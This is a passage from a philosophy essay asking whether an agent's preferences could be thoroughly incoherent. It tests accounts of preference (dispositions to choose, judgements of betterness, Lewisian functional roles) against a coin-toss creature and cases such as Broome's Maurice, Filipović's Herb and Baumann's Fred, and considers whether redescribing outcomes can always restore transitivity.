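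Davidson would presumably say that this creature has no preferences, because it lacks the coherent background that attitudes need. Others would say that it has preferences but that they are incoherent. The two sides may only be using the word "preference" differently. We can test this by comparing the creature with a twin that works in exactly the same way, but whose 190 coin tosses happened to fit a single ranking from best to worst. This is possible, though the chance is below one in 10³⁸. If neither creature has preferences on a given account of preference, then the cycles aren't the reason the coin-toss creature lacks them. If only the orderly twin has them, the account makes coherence a condition of having preferences, and its defenders need to justify that condition.

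### Dispositions to choose

On the behavioural interpretation of decision theory, which is still common in economics, an agent prefers x to y, roughly, if it chooses x over y or would do so if given the choice. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends a reading of this kind. On this account, both creatures have preferences, and the coin-toss creature's are thoroughly incoherent. Such a creature would be easy to build, so anyone who thinks incoherent preferences are impossible has to reject this account.

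One way to reject it is to reserve the word "preference" for rankings. Economists have proved representation theorems about choices as well as preferences. These theorems show that choices that meet certain consistency conditions are the ones a ranking would produce. If a preference is a place in that ranking, the orderly twin has preferences and the coin-toss creature has none. But both creatures reliably take the apple over the pear, through the same mechanism, and differ only in how the coins fell for other pairs. Refusing to call the coin-toss creature's disposition a preference wouldn't teach us anything about the creature.

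In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood makes the better objection that being disposed to prefer something differs from actually preferring it, as being soluble differs from dissolving. Someone might be disposed to have a credence of 0.7 in rain and also a credence of 0.4 in no rain. Wedgwood thinks this isn't clearly irrational if the person never has both credences at once. The coin-toss creature looks up one entry at a time, so perhaps it never has more than one actual preference at a time, and one preference can't form a cycle.

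But Wedgwood also suggests that a preference might be a conditional choice, such as "If I choose either A or B, it will be A." Suppose someone makes this choice and also decides that if she chooses B or C it will be B, and that if she chooses C or A it will be C. Taking B breaks the first resolution, taking C breaks the second, and taking A breaks the third, so she can keep all three only by taking nothing. This is a bad set of plans, but people do make plans that they can't carry out together, so conditional choices can be cyclic too.

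The behavioural account makes incoherence easy to find but hard to criticise. Yasgur (2011), in *Reasons, Rationality and Preferences*, reports the economist Amartya Sen's argument that if preferences are just choices, someone who chooses x over y today has no reason not to choose y over x tomorrow. We have a reason to expect consistency only if a lasting attitude lies behind the choices. According to Yasgur, the economist Michael Mandler extends the point. We can make anyone choose between two options by threatening her with something much worse if she refuses, so if preferences are choices, they are complete. But her choice may not reflect a view about which option is better for her, and the money-pump argument for transitivity, as Mandler reads it, treats preferences as judgements about welfare. He concludes that rationality can require completeness or transitivity, depending on what preferences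 are, but not both.

The coin-toss creature fits this argument. It can choose from every pair, so its preferences are complete, but it has no opinion about its own welfare, so a money pump can't show that it is neglecting what it thinks is good for it. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that we can justify a ban on cyclic dispositions only to agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations. The creature need not want such stability.

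Using these arguments to defend the impossibility claim would make it trivially true, as a theory without axioms would. If transitivity isn't a rational requirement on dispositions to choose, a creature with cyclic dispositions may not be far from every defensible theory, but the same reasoning would apply to any table of pairwise choices.

### Judgements about what is better

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, takes a preference to be a total comparative evaluation. As Thoma summarizes this view, an agent prefers a to b if and only if she evaluates a as better than b, taking all relevant considerations into account. Wedgwood doubts that this differs from Joyce's view that preferences are all-things-considered judgements about desirability.

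Someone's judgements about what is better can be cyclic even if betterness itself can't be. The philosopher John Broome argues that if a is better than b and b is better than c, then a must be better than c, just as with "older than". But someone might hear from one friend that Ann is older than Ben, from another that Ben is older than Cal, and from a third that Cal is older than Ann. She could believe all of this for years without noticing that it can't be true. Similarly, someone can make cyclic judgements of betterness, though if Broome is right, at least one of them must be mistaken.

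The coin-toss creature has no preferences of this kind because it doesn't evaluate anything. It takes the apple because a coin landed heads. Its orderly twin doesn't evaluate anything either, so the cycles in the creature's choices aren't the reason it lacks these preferences.

To test the account fairly, we need someone who does make judgements. Suppose a wine judge compares every pair of twenty wines, one pair an evening for 190 evenings. Each time, she weighs everything she notices and decides which wine is better. What she notices depends partly on chance, such as what she ate for lunch, so the scent may decide her verdict one evening and the aftertaste another. She writes down each verdict and relies on it afterwards. Her notebook could match the coin-toss table entry for entry, even though every verdict in it would be a total comparative evaluation.

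Although her verdicts on the wines are disorderly, there is good evidence that she has the concept of betterness and has applied it badly. She ranks knives and train services in the ordinary way, and if a friend showed her three verdicts that formed a cycle, she would be embarrassed and want to taste the wines again. We would have less reason to think someone had the concept if she never drew the usual inferences about anything and saw nothing wrong when others pointed out her cycles. So we can have thoroughly incoherent judgements about a large set of options. The definition of preference as a judgement doesn't settle whether all of someone's judgements of betterness could be like this. That depends on Davidson's argument about what it takes to have a concept.

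Hausman also describes preference by its role. According to Wedgwood, Hausman takes the main role of preference, at least in a rational agent, to be satisfying the axioms of ordinal utility theory, such as completeness and transitivity, and combining with beliefs to determine choices. Without the words "at least in a rational agent", cyclic preferences would be impossible by definition. Hausman doesn't intend this. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, he describes preferences as subjective states that help to cause choices, and remarks that few economists think the axioms are universal truths.

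### Definitions that guarantee coherence

Wedgwood notes that in ordinary English, preferring one thing to another can also mean liking it more. Someone may like coffee better with cream but choose it black because her doctor has told her to avoid cream. If liking one thing more just means getting more pleasure from it, and pleasures lie on a single scale, then likings, like Sobel's degrees of welcomeness, can't be cyclic. The wine judge's likings wouldn't be cyclic either, even if her notebook contained many cycles.

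Wedgwood gives a more extreme example, which he calls "silly". Suppose we define preferring A to B as expecting to gain more money from A than from B. If a person's credences obey the laws of probability, her preferences in this sense must be transitive and satisfy independence. But they have little to do with rational choice. Someone who always chose what she preferred in this sense would refuse to pay $2,100 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $200,000, because her expected loss without insurance is only $2,000. She would also pay any price for a ticket in the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The ticket pays $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 if it comes on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected payment (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, 1/8 × $8, and so on), and there are infinitely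 many possible results, so the expected payment is infinite.

Under this definition, people with probabilistic credences cannot have incoherent preferences. But adopting it would not change the wine judge's verdicts, and the coin-toss creature would still take the apple over the pear, the pear over the fig and the fig over the apple.

### States that play the right role

Lewis thought preference and decision theory were connected by more than a convenient definition. In a passage that Thoma quotes, he called decision theory "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons", drawn out and made systematic. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain how he turned common-sense psychology into definitions of mental states. We collect platitudes, such as that injury typically causes pain and that pain typically causes people to try to avoid it. We then join them into one long sentence and replace each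 mental word with a variable, so that the sentence describes states x, y and z with certain causes, effects and connections to one another. Pain is whatever state fits the variable that replaced "pain". In *Psychophysical and Theoretical*, Lewis describes a mental state as the occupant of a causal role. He allowed that common sense might contain some mistakes, so a state can qualify if it comes close enough to playing the role.

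What is the role of preferring apples to pears? Someone with this preference usually does most of the following:

- takes the apple when someone offers her both
- gives up something small to exchange a pear for an apple
- opens the box that she believes has the apple in it
- takes an apple over a fig, if she prefers pears to figs

The coin-toss creature does only the first of these reliably. It wouldn't cross the room for an apple or open a box to find one, and neither would its orderly twin. By this standard neither creature has preferences, and whether they are coherent again makes little difference.

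But we can improve the creature by giving it beliefs about where things are, making it work and pay for what its table favours, and making it stop trying when it learns that a box is empty, while leaving the coin-toss table as it is. Its states then fit everything on the list except the line about figs, which states transitivity and which many of its trios violate. Whether these states are close enough to being preferences depends on how much transitivity matters. If every platitude counts equally, they probably are. But if decision theory is the core of the role, transitivity may count for much more than the rest. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's account of Lewis suggests that it does count for more, because Lewis's interpreter has to attribute preferences that satisfy Jeffrey's axioms.

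"Near enough" doesn't determine how much weight each part of the role gets. The example of the painter's tubes of paint is a reason to give transitivity a great deal of weight, since we often explain what people do by saying that they liked one option best. But someone who gives transitivity more weight than everything else combined, without a further reason, has again made incoherent preferences impossible by definition. Other functionalists describe a less demanding role. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) say that preferences play the role of motivating an agent's actions. The improved creature's states also motivate its actions.

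### The madman and his kind

Lewis also had a reason for not requiring a state to play its usual role in every individual. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain", he imagined a man whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and who has no wish to avoid it. He also imagined a Martian who avoids injury much as we do, although nothing in its body resembles a human nervous system. For Alter, Howell and Kind, in *Mad Pain Martian Pain*, the puzzle is how a physicalist theory can allow for both kinds of pain. If pain is whatever plays the role of pain in the individual who has it, the Martian is in pain but the madman isn't. Eric Schwitzgebel calls this view "flat-footed functionalism" in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011).

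Lewis answers that someone is in pain if he is in the state that plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. A population is more appropriate if it is us, since "pain" is our word, if the individual belongs to it, if he is not exceptional in it, and if it is a natural kind, such as a species. The madman is exceptional among humans, but he counts as being in pain because he is human and is in the state that plays the role of pain in humans generally. *Lewisian Semantics for Restricted Type-Identities* simplifies the condition by requiring that the state play that role in normal members of the individual's kind.

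Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, extended this to beliefs and desires. He compared the madman to a defective pocket calculator. In calculators of a certain model, a particular hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of its effects in those calculators. One calculator has a manufacturing fault, so the same state has different effects in it. Lewis says that when the faulty calculator is in that state, it still has that number in register 17. Similarly, a man might want fame because he is in the state that is a desire for fame in other people, even though nobody would attribute this desire to him from considering him alone.

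This implies that the coin-toss creature could have genuine preferences. Suppose the other members of its species fill in their tables by tasting things, and their choices are orderly. In them, a certain state of a certain memory cell is a preference for apples over pears. An accident before birth filled the coin-toss creature's cells at random, but when its cell is in that state, it too prefers apples to pears, just as the faulty calculator has the number in its register. The same is true of the other 189 cells, so the creature's genuine preferences form hundreds of cycles.

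Lewis therefore can't use his theory to defend the impossibility claim, which concerns every possible agent. Even if decision theory is part of what makes a state a preference, one individual's preferences can be very far from satisfying the axioms. He could defend a claim about kinds, since he says that exceptional cases "cannot be too common". Assuming that the role of preference requires coherence, no state would play that role in the species' normal members if every member had a coin-toss table, so none of them would have preferences.

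Even the claim about kinds needs some qualification. Lewis thinks we should look for the interpretation that does best overall, across different individuals, times and some of the ways things might have been. A species could have had orderly preferences for a million years before an infection scrambled every living member's table. If we give the earlier generations enough weight, all the living members have incoherent preferences. Lewis also admits that it may be unclear which kind an individual belongs to, in which case its attitudes may be indeterminate.

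Whether an individual has preferences can depend greatly on which kind we assign it to. Suppose the orderly twin has no relatives, so its kind contains only the twin and the ways it might have been. Since the coins could have fallen differently, nearly all of these possible creatures have disorderly tables. The twin is then the exception, and it may have no preferences even though it never makes an incoherent choice. On Lewis's view, an individual's own coherence may be neither necessary nor sufficient for it to have preferences.

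This is hard to accept. It implies that two exactly alike creatures could differ in whether they want an apple just because their relatives are different. Lewis admitted that a person's mental states don't seem to depend on other people in this way, and offered his view as a compromise between that intuition and the intuition that a madman can be in pain. Elliott raises a further problem in *Of Mice and Madmen*. If a scheme of interpretation covers a large population, changing the attitudes it assigns to one individual hardly affects how well it fits the population. Elliott argues that for any individual and any internally consistent set of attitudes, there is likely to be a best-fitting scheme on which the individual has those attitudes. If so, we could interpret the coin-toss creature as having any coherent preferences we liked. Lewis might reply that a scheme should identify each attitude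 with the same physical state throughout the kind, as he recommends, which would make it harder to treat one individual as a special case.

Someone who finds these consequences unacceptable can go back to considering only the role a state plays in the individual. But then she has to decide whether the improved creature's states come close enough to playing the usual role, and she can no longer use the madman to explain how people can have attitudes that don't play it.

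### Behavioural and mentalistic readings

These disagreements reflect a broader dispute about how to interpret decision theory. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, distinguishes two interpretations. The mentalistic one treats credences and utilities as psychologically real, while the behaviouristic one treats them only as representations of preferences. He argues that the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing people, but that we need the behaviouristic one to say how they should choose. Sen's argument seems to count against the second claim, since it implies that we need something underlying a person's choices to explain why those choices should be consistent.

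Dietrich and List defend mentalism. They distinguish the view that choices are the only evidence economists should use from the view that economists shouldn't believe in anything except choices. One can hold the first view without the second, just as archaeologists study broken pots to learn how people lived. In an example they borrow from Sen, a polite dinner guest takes the medium apple when there are three sizes, but the small one when the large apple is gone. Several hypotheses about his motives fit these choices, but they may lead to different predictions about what he would say about his reasons or do in other situations.

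Suppose we offered the coin-toss creature the wine judge's twenty wines, with a table that matched her notebook. The two would make the same choices between pairs. A behaviourist who thinks preferences are nothing more than choices would have to say that they had the same preferences. A mentalist can say that only the judge has evaluated anything, and can look for evidence by asking her why she chose as she did.

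Mentalism still allows incoherent preferences. Dietrich and List think we should believe in preferences because our best theories of decision-making include them, much as physicists believe in electrons. They also deny that a theory of behaviour must represent people as maximising anything. So if the best theory of the improved creature includes 190 states that motivate its choices and fit no ranking, their argument gives us a reason to believe in those states, and no reason to require a ranking before we call them preferences.

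Thoma thinks behaviourism has the advantage of generality. People choose from habit, on impulse or after long thought, and researchers have also usefully applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. A behaviourist can use the same theory in all these cases without knowing what goes on inside the chooser. Thoma also argues that mentalists attribute too much to people. A person may simply want some coffee, but decision theory requires her to have preferences about much more detailed outcomes, such as drinking coffee in the morning when she isn't late and there is enough left for her flatmate. She may choose sensibly without having a mental state about each such outcome.

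But this generality extends only to consistent choosers. Standard decision theory fits the orderly twin but not the coin-toss creature, because no utility function represents the creature's choices. A behaviourist who identifies preference with pairwise choice can therefore easily prove that incoherent preferences are possible, but the proof leaves open whether a mind could be incoherent. A mentalist's example would bear on that question, but she first has to show that her creature has a mind. On Francesco Guala's intermediate view, preferences are dispositions that depend on the agent's beliefs and that many different mechanisms could produce. The improved creature would have incoherent preferences on this view, but the original would have no preferences because it has no beliefs.

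Wedgwood also describes a version of the view that an agent has whatever preferences the best interpretation would attribute to her. On this version, the interpretation should, as far as possible, fit her choices, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and attribute preferences that are normal for someone in her circumstances. For the coin-toss creature the first two aims conflict, since any ranking contradicts at least one choice in every cycle. Its preferences are cyclic if fitting its choices comes first, but if the axioms come first, its preferences are coherent and it often chooses what it likes less. An interpreter who always puts the axioms first will never find an incoherent preference in any creature, and neither would one who relied only on Davidson's method.

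In the table below, "by definition" marks the accounts on which incoherent preferences are impossible whatever the creature is like.

| What a preference is | Does the coin-toss creature have preferences? | Does its orderly twin? | Are thoroughly incoherent preferences possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disposition to choose | Yes, incoherent ones | Yes | Yes |
| A place in a ranking that fits the agent's choices | No | Yes | No, by definition |
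| A judgement that one thing is better | No | No | Yes, at least about many options |
| More pleasure or more expected money | Only if it has pleasures or expectations | Only if it has pleasures or expectations | No, by definition |
| A state that plays the right role in the individual | No, but the improved creature may | No | Depends on the weight of transitivity |
| A state that plays the right role in the individual's kind | Yes, if its kind is orderly | Yes, if its kind is orderly | Yes for an individual, no for a whole kind |
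| Part of the best interpretation | Yes, but which ones depends on the interpreter's priorities | Yes | Yes if choices come first; no, by definition, if the axioms always do |

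## Can every apparent violation be redescribed as coherent choice?

The coin-toss creature might take an apple over a pear, a pear over a fig, and a fig over an apple. These choices form a cycle only if the apple it refuses in the third choice is the same option as the apple it takes in the first. A defender of the creature's coherence could say that these are different options, because the first apple is offered with a pear and the second with a fig.

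People often have good reasons to redescribe options in this way. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives a version of Sen's polite dinner guest in which the host keeps whichever of two pieces of fruit the guest leaves. The guest would take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but he politely takes the small apple over the big one. His choices form a cycle if we describe them only as choices of fruit. But he also cares about manners, so taking a big apple when this leaves his host a small one is a different option from taking it when this leaves her an orange.

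### Maurice and the fourth option

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, discusses a man called Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it cowardly to turn down the mountains for home. Turning them down for Rome seems to him cultured, not cowardly.

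No utilities fit these three preferences. But Maurice can say that "home" stands for two different outcomes, and that he ranks four things, from best to worst:

- home, without having turned down the mountains (utility 4)
- Rome (3)
- mountaineering (2)
- home, having turned down the mountains (1)

Staying at home is worth 4 when the alternative is Rome, but only 1 when the alternative is mountaineering. Rome is worth 3 and mountaineering 2. Maurice still chooses home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home, but his preferences no longer form a cycle.

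This ranking commits Maurice to preferences he can never act on. For example, he must rank being at home without having turned down mountaineering above going mountaineering. He can't choose between them, because if mountaineering is on offer and he stays at home, he has turned it down.

### Every table of choices passes

But the same method works for people whose preferences make much less sense. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a high return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He likes the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault but hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. If "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb can rank the first highest and the second lowest, and his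 preferences are transitive.

We can redescribe any set of choices between pairs as coherent. If we count each of the coin-toss creature's options as a new outcome in every pair where it appears, its 190 pairs contain 380 outcomes, and each appears in only one choice. We then assign utility 1 to every outcome the creature takes and 0 to every outcome it refuses. This gives a complete and transitive ranking of all 380 outcomes, and every choice the creature makes maximises utility. The same method would have worked however the coins had landed.

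If redescription has no limit, nobody's choices between pairs can violate transitivity. The impossibility claim is then true of such choices but empty, because it rules none of them out. Learning that the creature satisfied transitivity would not let anyone predict whether it would take the apple or the fig. Unlimited redescription wouldn't help Davidson either, since it would make the creature no easier to understand.

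Broome used this problem against moderate Humeanism, the view that no single preference is irrational but a combination of preferences can be. The first claim follows David Hume, who wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Broome argued that moderate Humeans can't maintain both claims. If Herb may distinguish the two Fiat outcomes and prefer one to the other, his combination of preferences is rational, and by the same reasoning so is every other combination. If he may not, a single preference can be irrational.

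### Changes of mind

A defender of the axioms can also leave the options as they are and say that the agent changed his mind. Suppose Maurice chooses home over Rome on Monday, Rome over mountaineering on Tuesday, and mountaineering over home on Wednesday. If he ranked home first, Rome second and mountaineering last on Monday and Tuesday, but ranked mountaineering first by Wednesday, his preferences were coherent on each day.

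Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, argues that charitable interpretation makes decision theory's consistency requirements "vacuously inviolable", even though people do behave inconsistently. Davidson had said that the theory restricts only "a temporal cross-section" of someone's disposition to choose. But people compare pairs of options one after another, and a single choice between two things is always compatible with some transitive ranking. A charitable interpreter can therefore treat any later conflict as a new preference.

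Piper thinks that calling preferences lasting dispositions, as Davidson and colleagues did in 1955, doesn't help, because someone who changes his mind after every choice simply has a series of momentary rankings. Asking for a whole ranking at once doesn't help either. A man asked to press one of several buttons, each standing for a different order of three things, would need time to read each order and could change his mind while reading.

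Piper is right that three choices can't settle whether Maurice changed his mind, but he either did or didn't, and there can be evidence about which. As Piper notes, the psychologist Amos Tversky admitted that a change of taste can always explain the choices if nobody repeats them. Suppose we repeat them every week for a year, asking the three questions in a random order each time, and Maurice always gives the same answers. The charitable interpreter then has to say that Maurice's ranking changes whenever the question does, and always in the same way. It's much simpler to say that he has three lasting preferences. For the coin-toss creature, we can inspect its memory and see that no entry has changed.

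The claim that apparent violations are changes of mind is therefore false of some possible agents, unless "change of mind" just means whatever makes the next choice coherent. Under that definition, the claim is as uninformative as unlimited redescription.

Even when people really change their minds, a requirement that applies separately at each moment is very weak. Thoma points out that someone could keep her cyclic preferences most of the time and adjust them briefly to avoid a money pump, violating transitivity before and after the adjustment but not during it.

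### Limits on what is worth wanting

Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. An alternative is to divide outcomes as finely as we like, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Filipović quotes Broome as saying that these are essentially the same condition. If there is only one Fiat outcome, Herb's preferences form a cycle of three. If there are two and he must be indifferent between them, he prefers the first Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to the second Fiat. He violates transitivity in both cases. Maurice doesn't, as long as staying at home really is cowardly when he could go mountaineering, because the cowardice makes staying at home worse.

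Broome's rule leaves incoherence possible only by relying on claims about what it is rational to want, and it can be hard to know which of these claims to accept. In a variation by Filipović, Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly makes staying at home worse, then Herb's hatred of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen would seem to make buying Fiat worse too. If feeling silly doesn't make staying at home worse, Maurice can ask why he should ignore something he minds. Filipović thinks we can't decide whether the value of the outcome has changed until we know whether Maurice may treat the outcomes as different, which is what the rule was supposed to tell us.

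This problem is less serious when the feeling has effects of its own. Embarrassment makes an evening worse, whether or not the embarrassment is reasonable. Herb's hatred could count for the same reason if it kept him awake at night, but then he could no longer claim that a high return was his only aim.

In *Decision Theory and Rationality* (2009), José Luis Bermúdez also objects that theories based on how good outcomes are can assess people's choices but can't guide them, because people can't use the relation "better than" in their own practical reasoning. This is a problem if decision theory is meant to give advice, but it doesn't affect whether incoherent preferences are possible.

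In *Natural Reasons* (1989), Susan Hurley argued for a limit on what people can want at all, not on what they can rationally want. In her view, consistency requirements have no content unless something restricts which distinctions a person's preferences can depend on. If nobody could care, for its own sake, whether the alternative to a Fiat share was a Renault share, an interpreter can't make Herb's preferences coherent by attributing this concern to him. His preferences would then be cyclic, and we wouldn't have to say that anything was wrong with what he wanted.

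But somebody has to decide which wants are possible, and it's hard to do that without relying on what makes sense to us as a reason. Some people collect misprinted stamps, and others refuse to sit in row 13. A list broad enough to include everything people have wanted might well include Herb's concern, and a stricter list would rule out desires that some people clearly have.

Hurley's limit is also a problem for Davidson. The woman choosing between three houses could avoid her cycle by treating "the small house, having turned down the large one" as a separate outcome. But her stated reason is that the difference between the two houses isn't worth $400, which is a comparison of the houses, not a further feature of the small one, and she never says she cares about having turned down the large one. An interpreter who wants to make her coherent but also to describe only what she cares about has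 reasons both for and against splitting the outcome, and Hurley's limit gives no reason to think that coherence should always take priority.

### Limits drawn from the agent's own concerns

Other philosophers have tried to limit redescription without judging what is worth wanting. Pettit (1991) argues in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology* that people want outcomes because of their properties. Mamou illustrates this view with John, who wants to go to the cinema tonight, although going would disappoint his mother. John both wants and doesn't want the same outcome, because it has two different properties. Pettit concludes that decision theory can't identify outcomes on its own and must rely on our everyday understanding of what people care about.

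On this view, we can distinguish Maurice's two ways of staying at home because he cares about not being a coward. Herb cares about returns, and a Fiat share pays the same return whatever he turned down to get it. So he has only three outcomes, and his preferences among them form a cycle. We can say this without criticising his aims. But "chosen instead of Volkswagen" is also a property of an outcome. If we exclude it because Herb doesn't care about it, the limit depends only on his psychology. If we exclude it because no sensible person would care about it, we are again making a claim about what is worth wanting.

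Filipović sets Pettit's view aside because Pettit accepts that it makes decision theory unable to guide choice. That limitation, like Bermúdez's objection, doesn't matter if we are only asking which preferences an agent could have.

Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, defends the Humean view by appealing to preferences that people can't act on. We can ask Maurice to imagine being at home without having turned down the mountains, and whether he prefers that to mountaineering. If he does, his ranking of four outcomes is genuine. If he prefers mountaineering, his preferences form a cycle even after the redescription, because he prefers being at home in this way to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to being at home in this way. Dreier also thinks Maurice is irrational if he never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care. On this view, preferences can be incoherent,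 and we can show this without any claim about what is worth wanting.

Mamou objects that someone could fail this test and still have reasonable preferences. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers mountaineering to home, and she loves Rome even more. But she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home, so she chooses home over Rome. She always prefers the mountains to home, so she fails the test that Maurice passes. The obvious answer is that we asked her about the wrong outcome. She distinguishes between going to Rome when she could have stayed at home and going when she couldn't, so we should ask whether she would prefer Rome to home if she didn't have to turn down home to go there.

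Mamou expects this answer and replies that people would have to check a great many imaginary comparisons. Twenty options could yield 380 outcomes, which make 72,010 pairs, and only 190 of these are choices anyone could face. But an agent can have coherent preferences without checking them all, just as she can have consistent beliefs without checking every combination.

A more serious objection is that Herb could pass the test. Filipović points out that Herb might well prefer "Fiat instead of Renault" to Volkswagen, and to "Fiat instead of Volkswagen", which are the imaginary preferences he needs. The coin-toss creature can't fail the test, because it has no imaginary preferences and we can always fill the gaps with the utilities of 1 and 0 from earlier. Dreier's test therefore detects incoherence only in agents who can make the imaginary comparisons and whose answers conflict with their choices.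 The test is a much weaker constraint than transitivity seemed to be, but a person could certainly fail it.

Mamou thinks the charge of emptiness rests on a mistake about what decision theory does. Anyone who applies the theory assumes that the description of the problem includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can say that three outcomes are enough to describe his problem, in which case his preferences are intransitive, or that he needs four, in which case they are transitive, but he can't say both. Decision theory doesn't determine which description is right, and Mamou proposes a separate theory of representation to do so.

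Jeffrey's theory might seem to avoid the problem because it lets us describe outcomes coarsely or finely and gives the same answer either way. If c is the probability that Maurice would be a coward if he stayed at home, the desirability of home is the average of its two versions:

Des(home) = 4(1 − c) + 1c = 4 − 3c.

If he doesn't know the alternative and c is 0.5, home is worth 2.5, between Rome and mountaineering. If he learns that the alternative is Rome, c falls to 0 and home is worth 4; if he learns that it is mountaineering, c rises to 1 and home is worth 1. He therefore makes his original three choices without violating Jeffrey's axioms. But a similar formula works for Herb, if the desirability of Fiat depends on how likely he thinks it is that the alternative is Volkswagen. As Mamou says, we still have to find out what the agent was really evaluating.

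### Is there a limit that is neither empty nor evaluative?

Filipović argues that every limit on redescription faces the same dilemma. If the agent's own interests determine which outcomes count as different, then the same interests both distinguish the outcomes and rank them, so almost any pattern of choice will be coherent. If something else determines which outcomes count as different, we need a further theory of which differences the agent may care about, and rationality is no longer only a matter of consistency.

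This also creates a dilemma for defenders of the impossibility claim. They need fine-grained descriptions to explain away people like Maurice. But if they allow any description that produces a coherent ranking, the claim is empty. If they don't, they have to show that nobody could be in Herb's position as described under the limit.

The best reply to Filipović is that we can learn people's interests from much more than their choices between pairs of options. Suppose Maurice is deciding between home and mountaineering when he hears that snow has closed the mountain. If he ranks four outcomes, he should be relieved, because he can now stay at home without being a coward. If he just prefers mountaineering to home, he should be disappointed. His reaction is evidence about whether staying at home is two outcomes for him or one, and we can use it without deciding whether he is right to care about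 cowardice.

The same test works for Herb. If he is glad to hear that Volkswagen shares are no longer for sale, because he can now buy Fiat without turning them down, he has an unusual concern besides his return, and his preferences may be coherent. If he is sorry, because he expected Volkswagen to pay more, we have no reason to treat buying Fiat with and without Volkswagen on offer as two different outcomes. In Filipović's other version of the case, Herb expects Italian shares to do worse than German ones because of Italy's subordination to Germany in the Second World War, but he considers this only when he compares the two. He must then either believe that Fiat's return depends on what he turned down, which would be very strange, or admit that he has overlooked something.

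A test like this would probably count many odd preferences as coherent, which a Humean should welcome, but it wouldn't count all of them. The coin-toss creature is neither relieved nor disappointed by anything, so the only reason to split its apple into two outcomes is to make its choices coherent. If its dispositions are preferences, they are still cyclic.

### Keeping the options coarse

Filipović prefers to give up finer descriptions altogether. On this proposal, an option is something that a person could choose, exchange and end up with regardless of what else was available. Staying home is a single option, whatever Maurice turned down to do it. A stolen $100 and a gift of $100 are still different options, because the difference between them doesn't depend on the alternatives. Maurice's feelings about cowardice are among his reasons for choosing, not part of the outcome.

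One argument for this proposal comes from the money pump. Suppose Maurice is booked to go mountaineering. He pays a little to go to Rome instead, and a little more to stay at home. When someone offers him mountaineering again, staying at home would be cowardly, so he pays a third time and is back where he started. His ranking of four outcomes is transitive, but it hasn't protected him from losing money. Broome thinks this is unfair to Maurice, and compares it to stealing his shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that the exploiter needs no knowledge that Maurice lacks. If transitivity is supposed to protect people from this kind of trade, it has to apply to things they can exchange.

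But if home is a single option, Maurice's preferences are cyclic, and he can still give a sensible reason for each of them. Filipović concludes that the requirements of rationality depend on the situation, and that transitivity isn't a universal one. Where different considerations apply to different pairs of options, Maurice might do better to follow the economist Herbert Simon's advice and take the first option that is good enough. He would then stop after one choice instead of going round the cycle. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer similarly judges rules of choice by how well they perform in a given environment. Filipović describes the proposal as only a brief draft and doesn't settle which rules suit which environments.

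This makes it easy to show that cyclic preferences are possible, since Maurice has them. His case doesn't refute the impossibility claim, because he may be close to meeting the requirements that apply to his own situation. But if we may assign any agent with cyclic preferences to a domain where transitivity isn't required, no one can be incoherent, and the claim is empty again. So we need a way to define the domains before we look at the agent's preferences.

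Baumann (2022) suggests one such boundary in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*. Fred can buy pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. He prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti, because each time the food is better and he hardly notices the extra $2. But he does notice the $4 difference between pizza and saltimbocca, so he prefers pizza to saltimbocca. Baumann represents each change as a gain or loss in utility.

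| Change | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

All three totals are positive, so Fred prefers every change and his preferences form a cycle. The changes in taste add up to zero, as they should when he ends up with the meal he started with, but the changes in money don't, because saving $4 at once matters far more to him than spending $2 twice. If they did, the three totals would also add up to zero and couldn't all be positive.

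Baumann concludes that preferences must be transitive only when a single criterion matters or when the criteria are linear. Fred's attitude to money isn't linear, so on this view he is rational. Kurt cares only about taste, yet he prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana, so he is irrational. Baumann suggests that transitivity seems to be built into the concept of a preference based on one criterion. But he concludes only that if Kurt does have these preferences, the best explanation is that he is irrational, not that Kurt is impossible.

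Like Herb, Kurt could defend himself by saying that he has two criteria, the taste of a fruit beside an apple and its taste beside a peach. To reject this defence, Baumann needs a way to count criteria, just as Broome needed a way to count outcomes. Kurt's feelings and experiences can again provide evidence. If a banana tastes worse to him after he has smelled a peach, he has a reason to distinguish the two cases, but if it tastes the same, he has only one criterion and his preferences are cyclic.

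## How far from the axioms is far, and from which theory's axioms?

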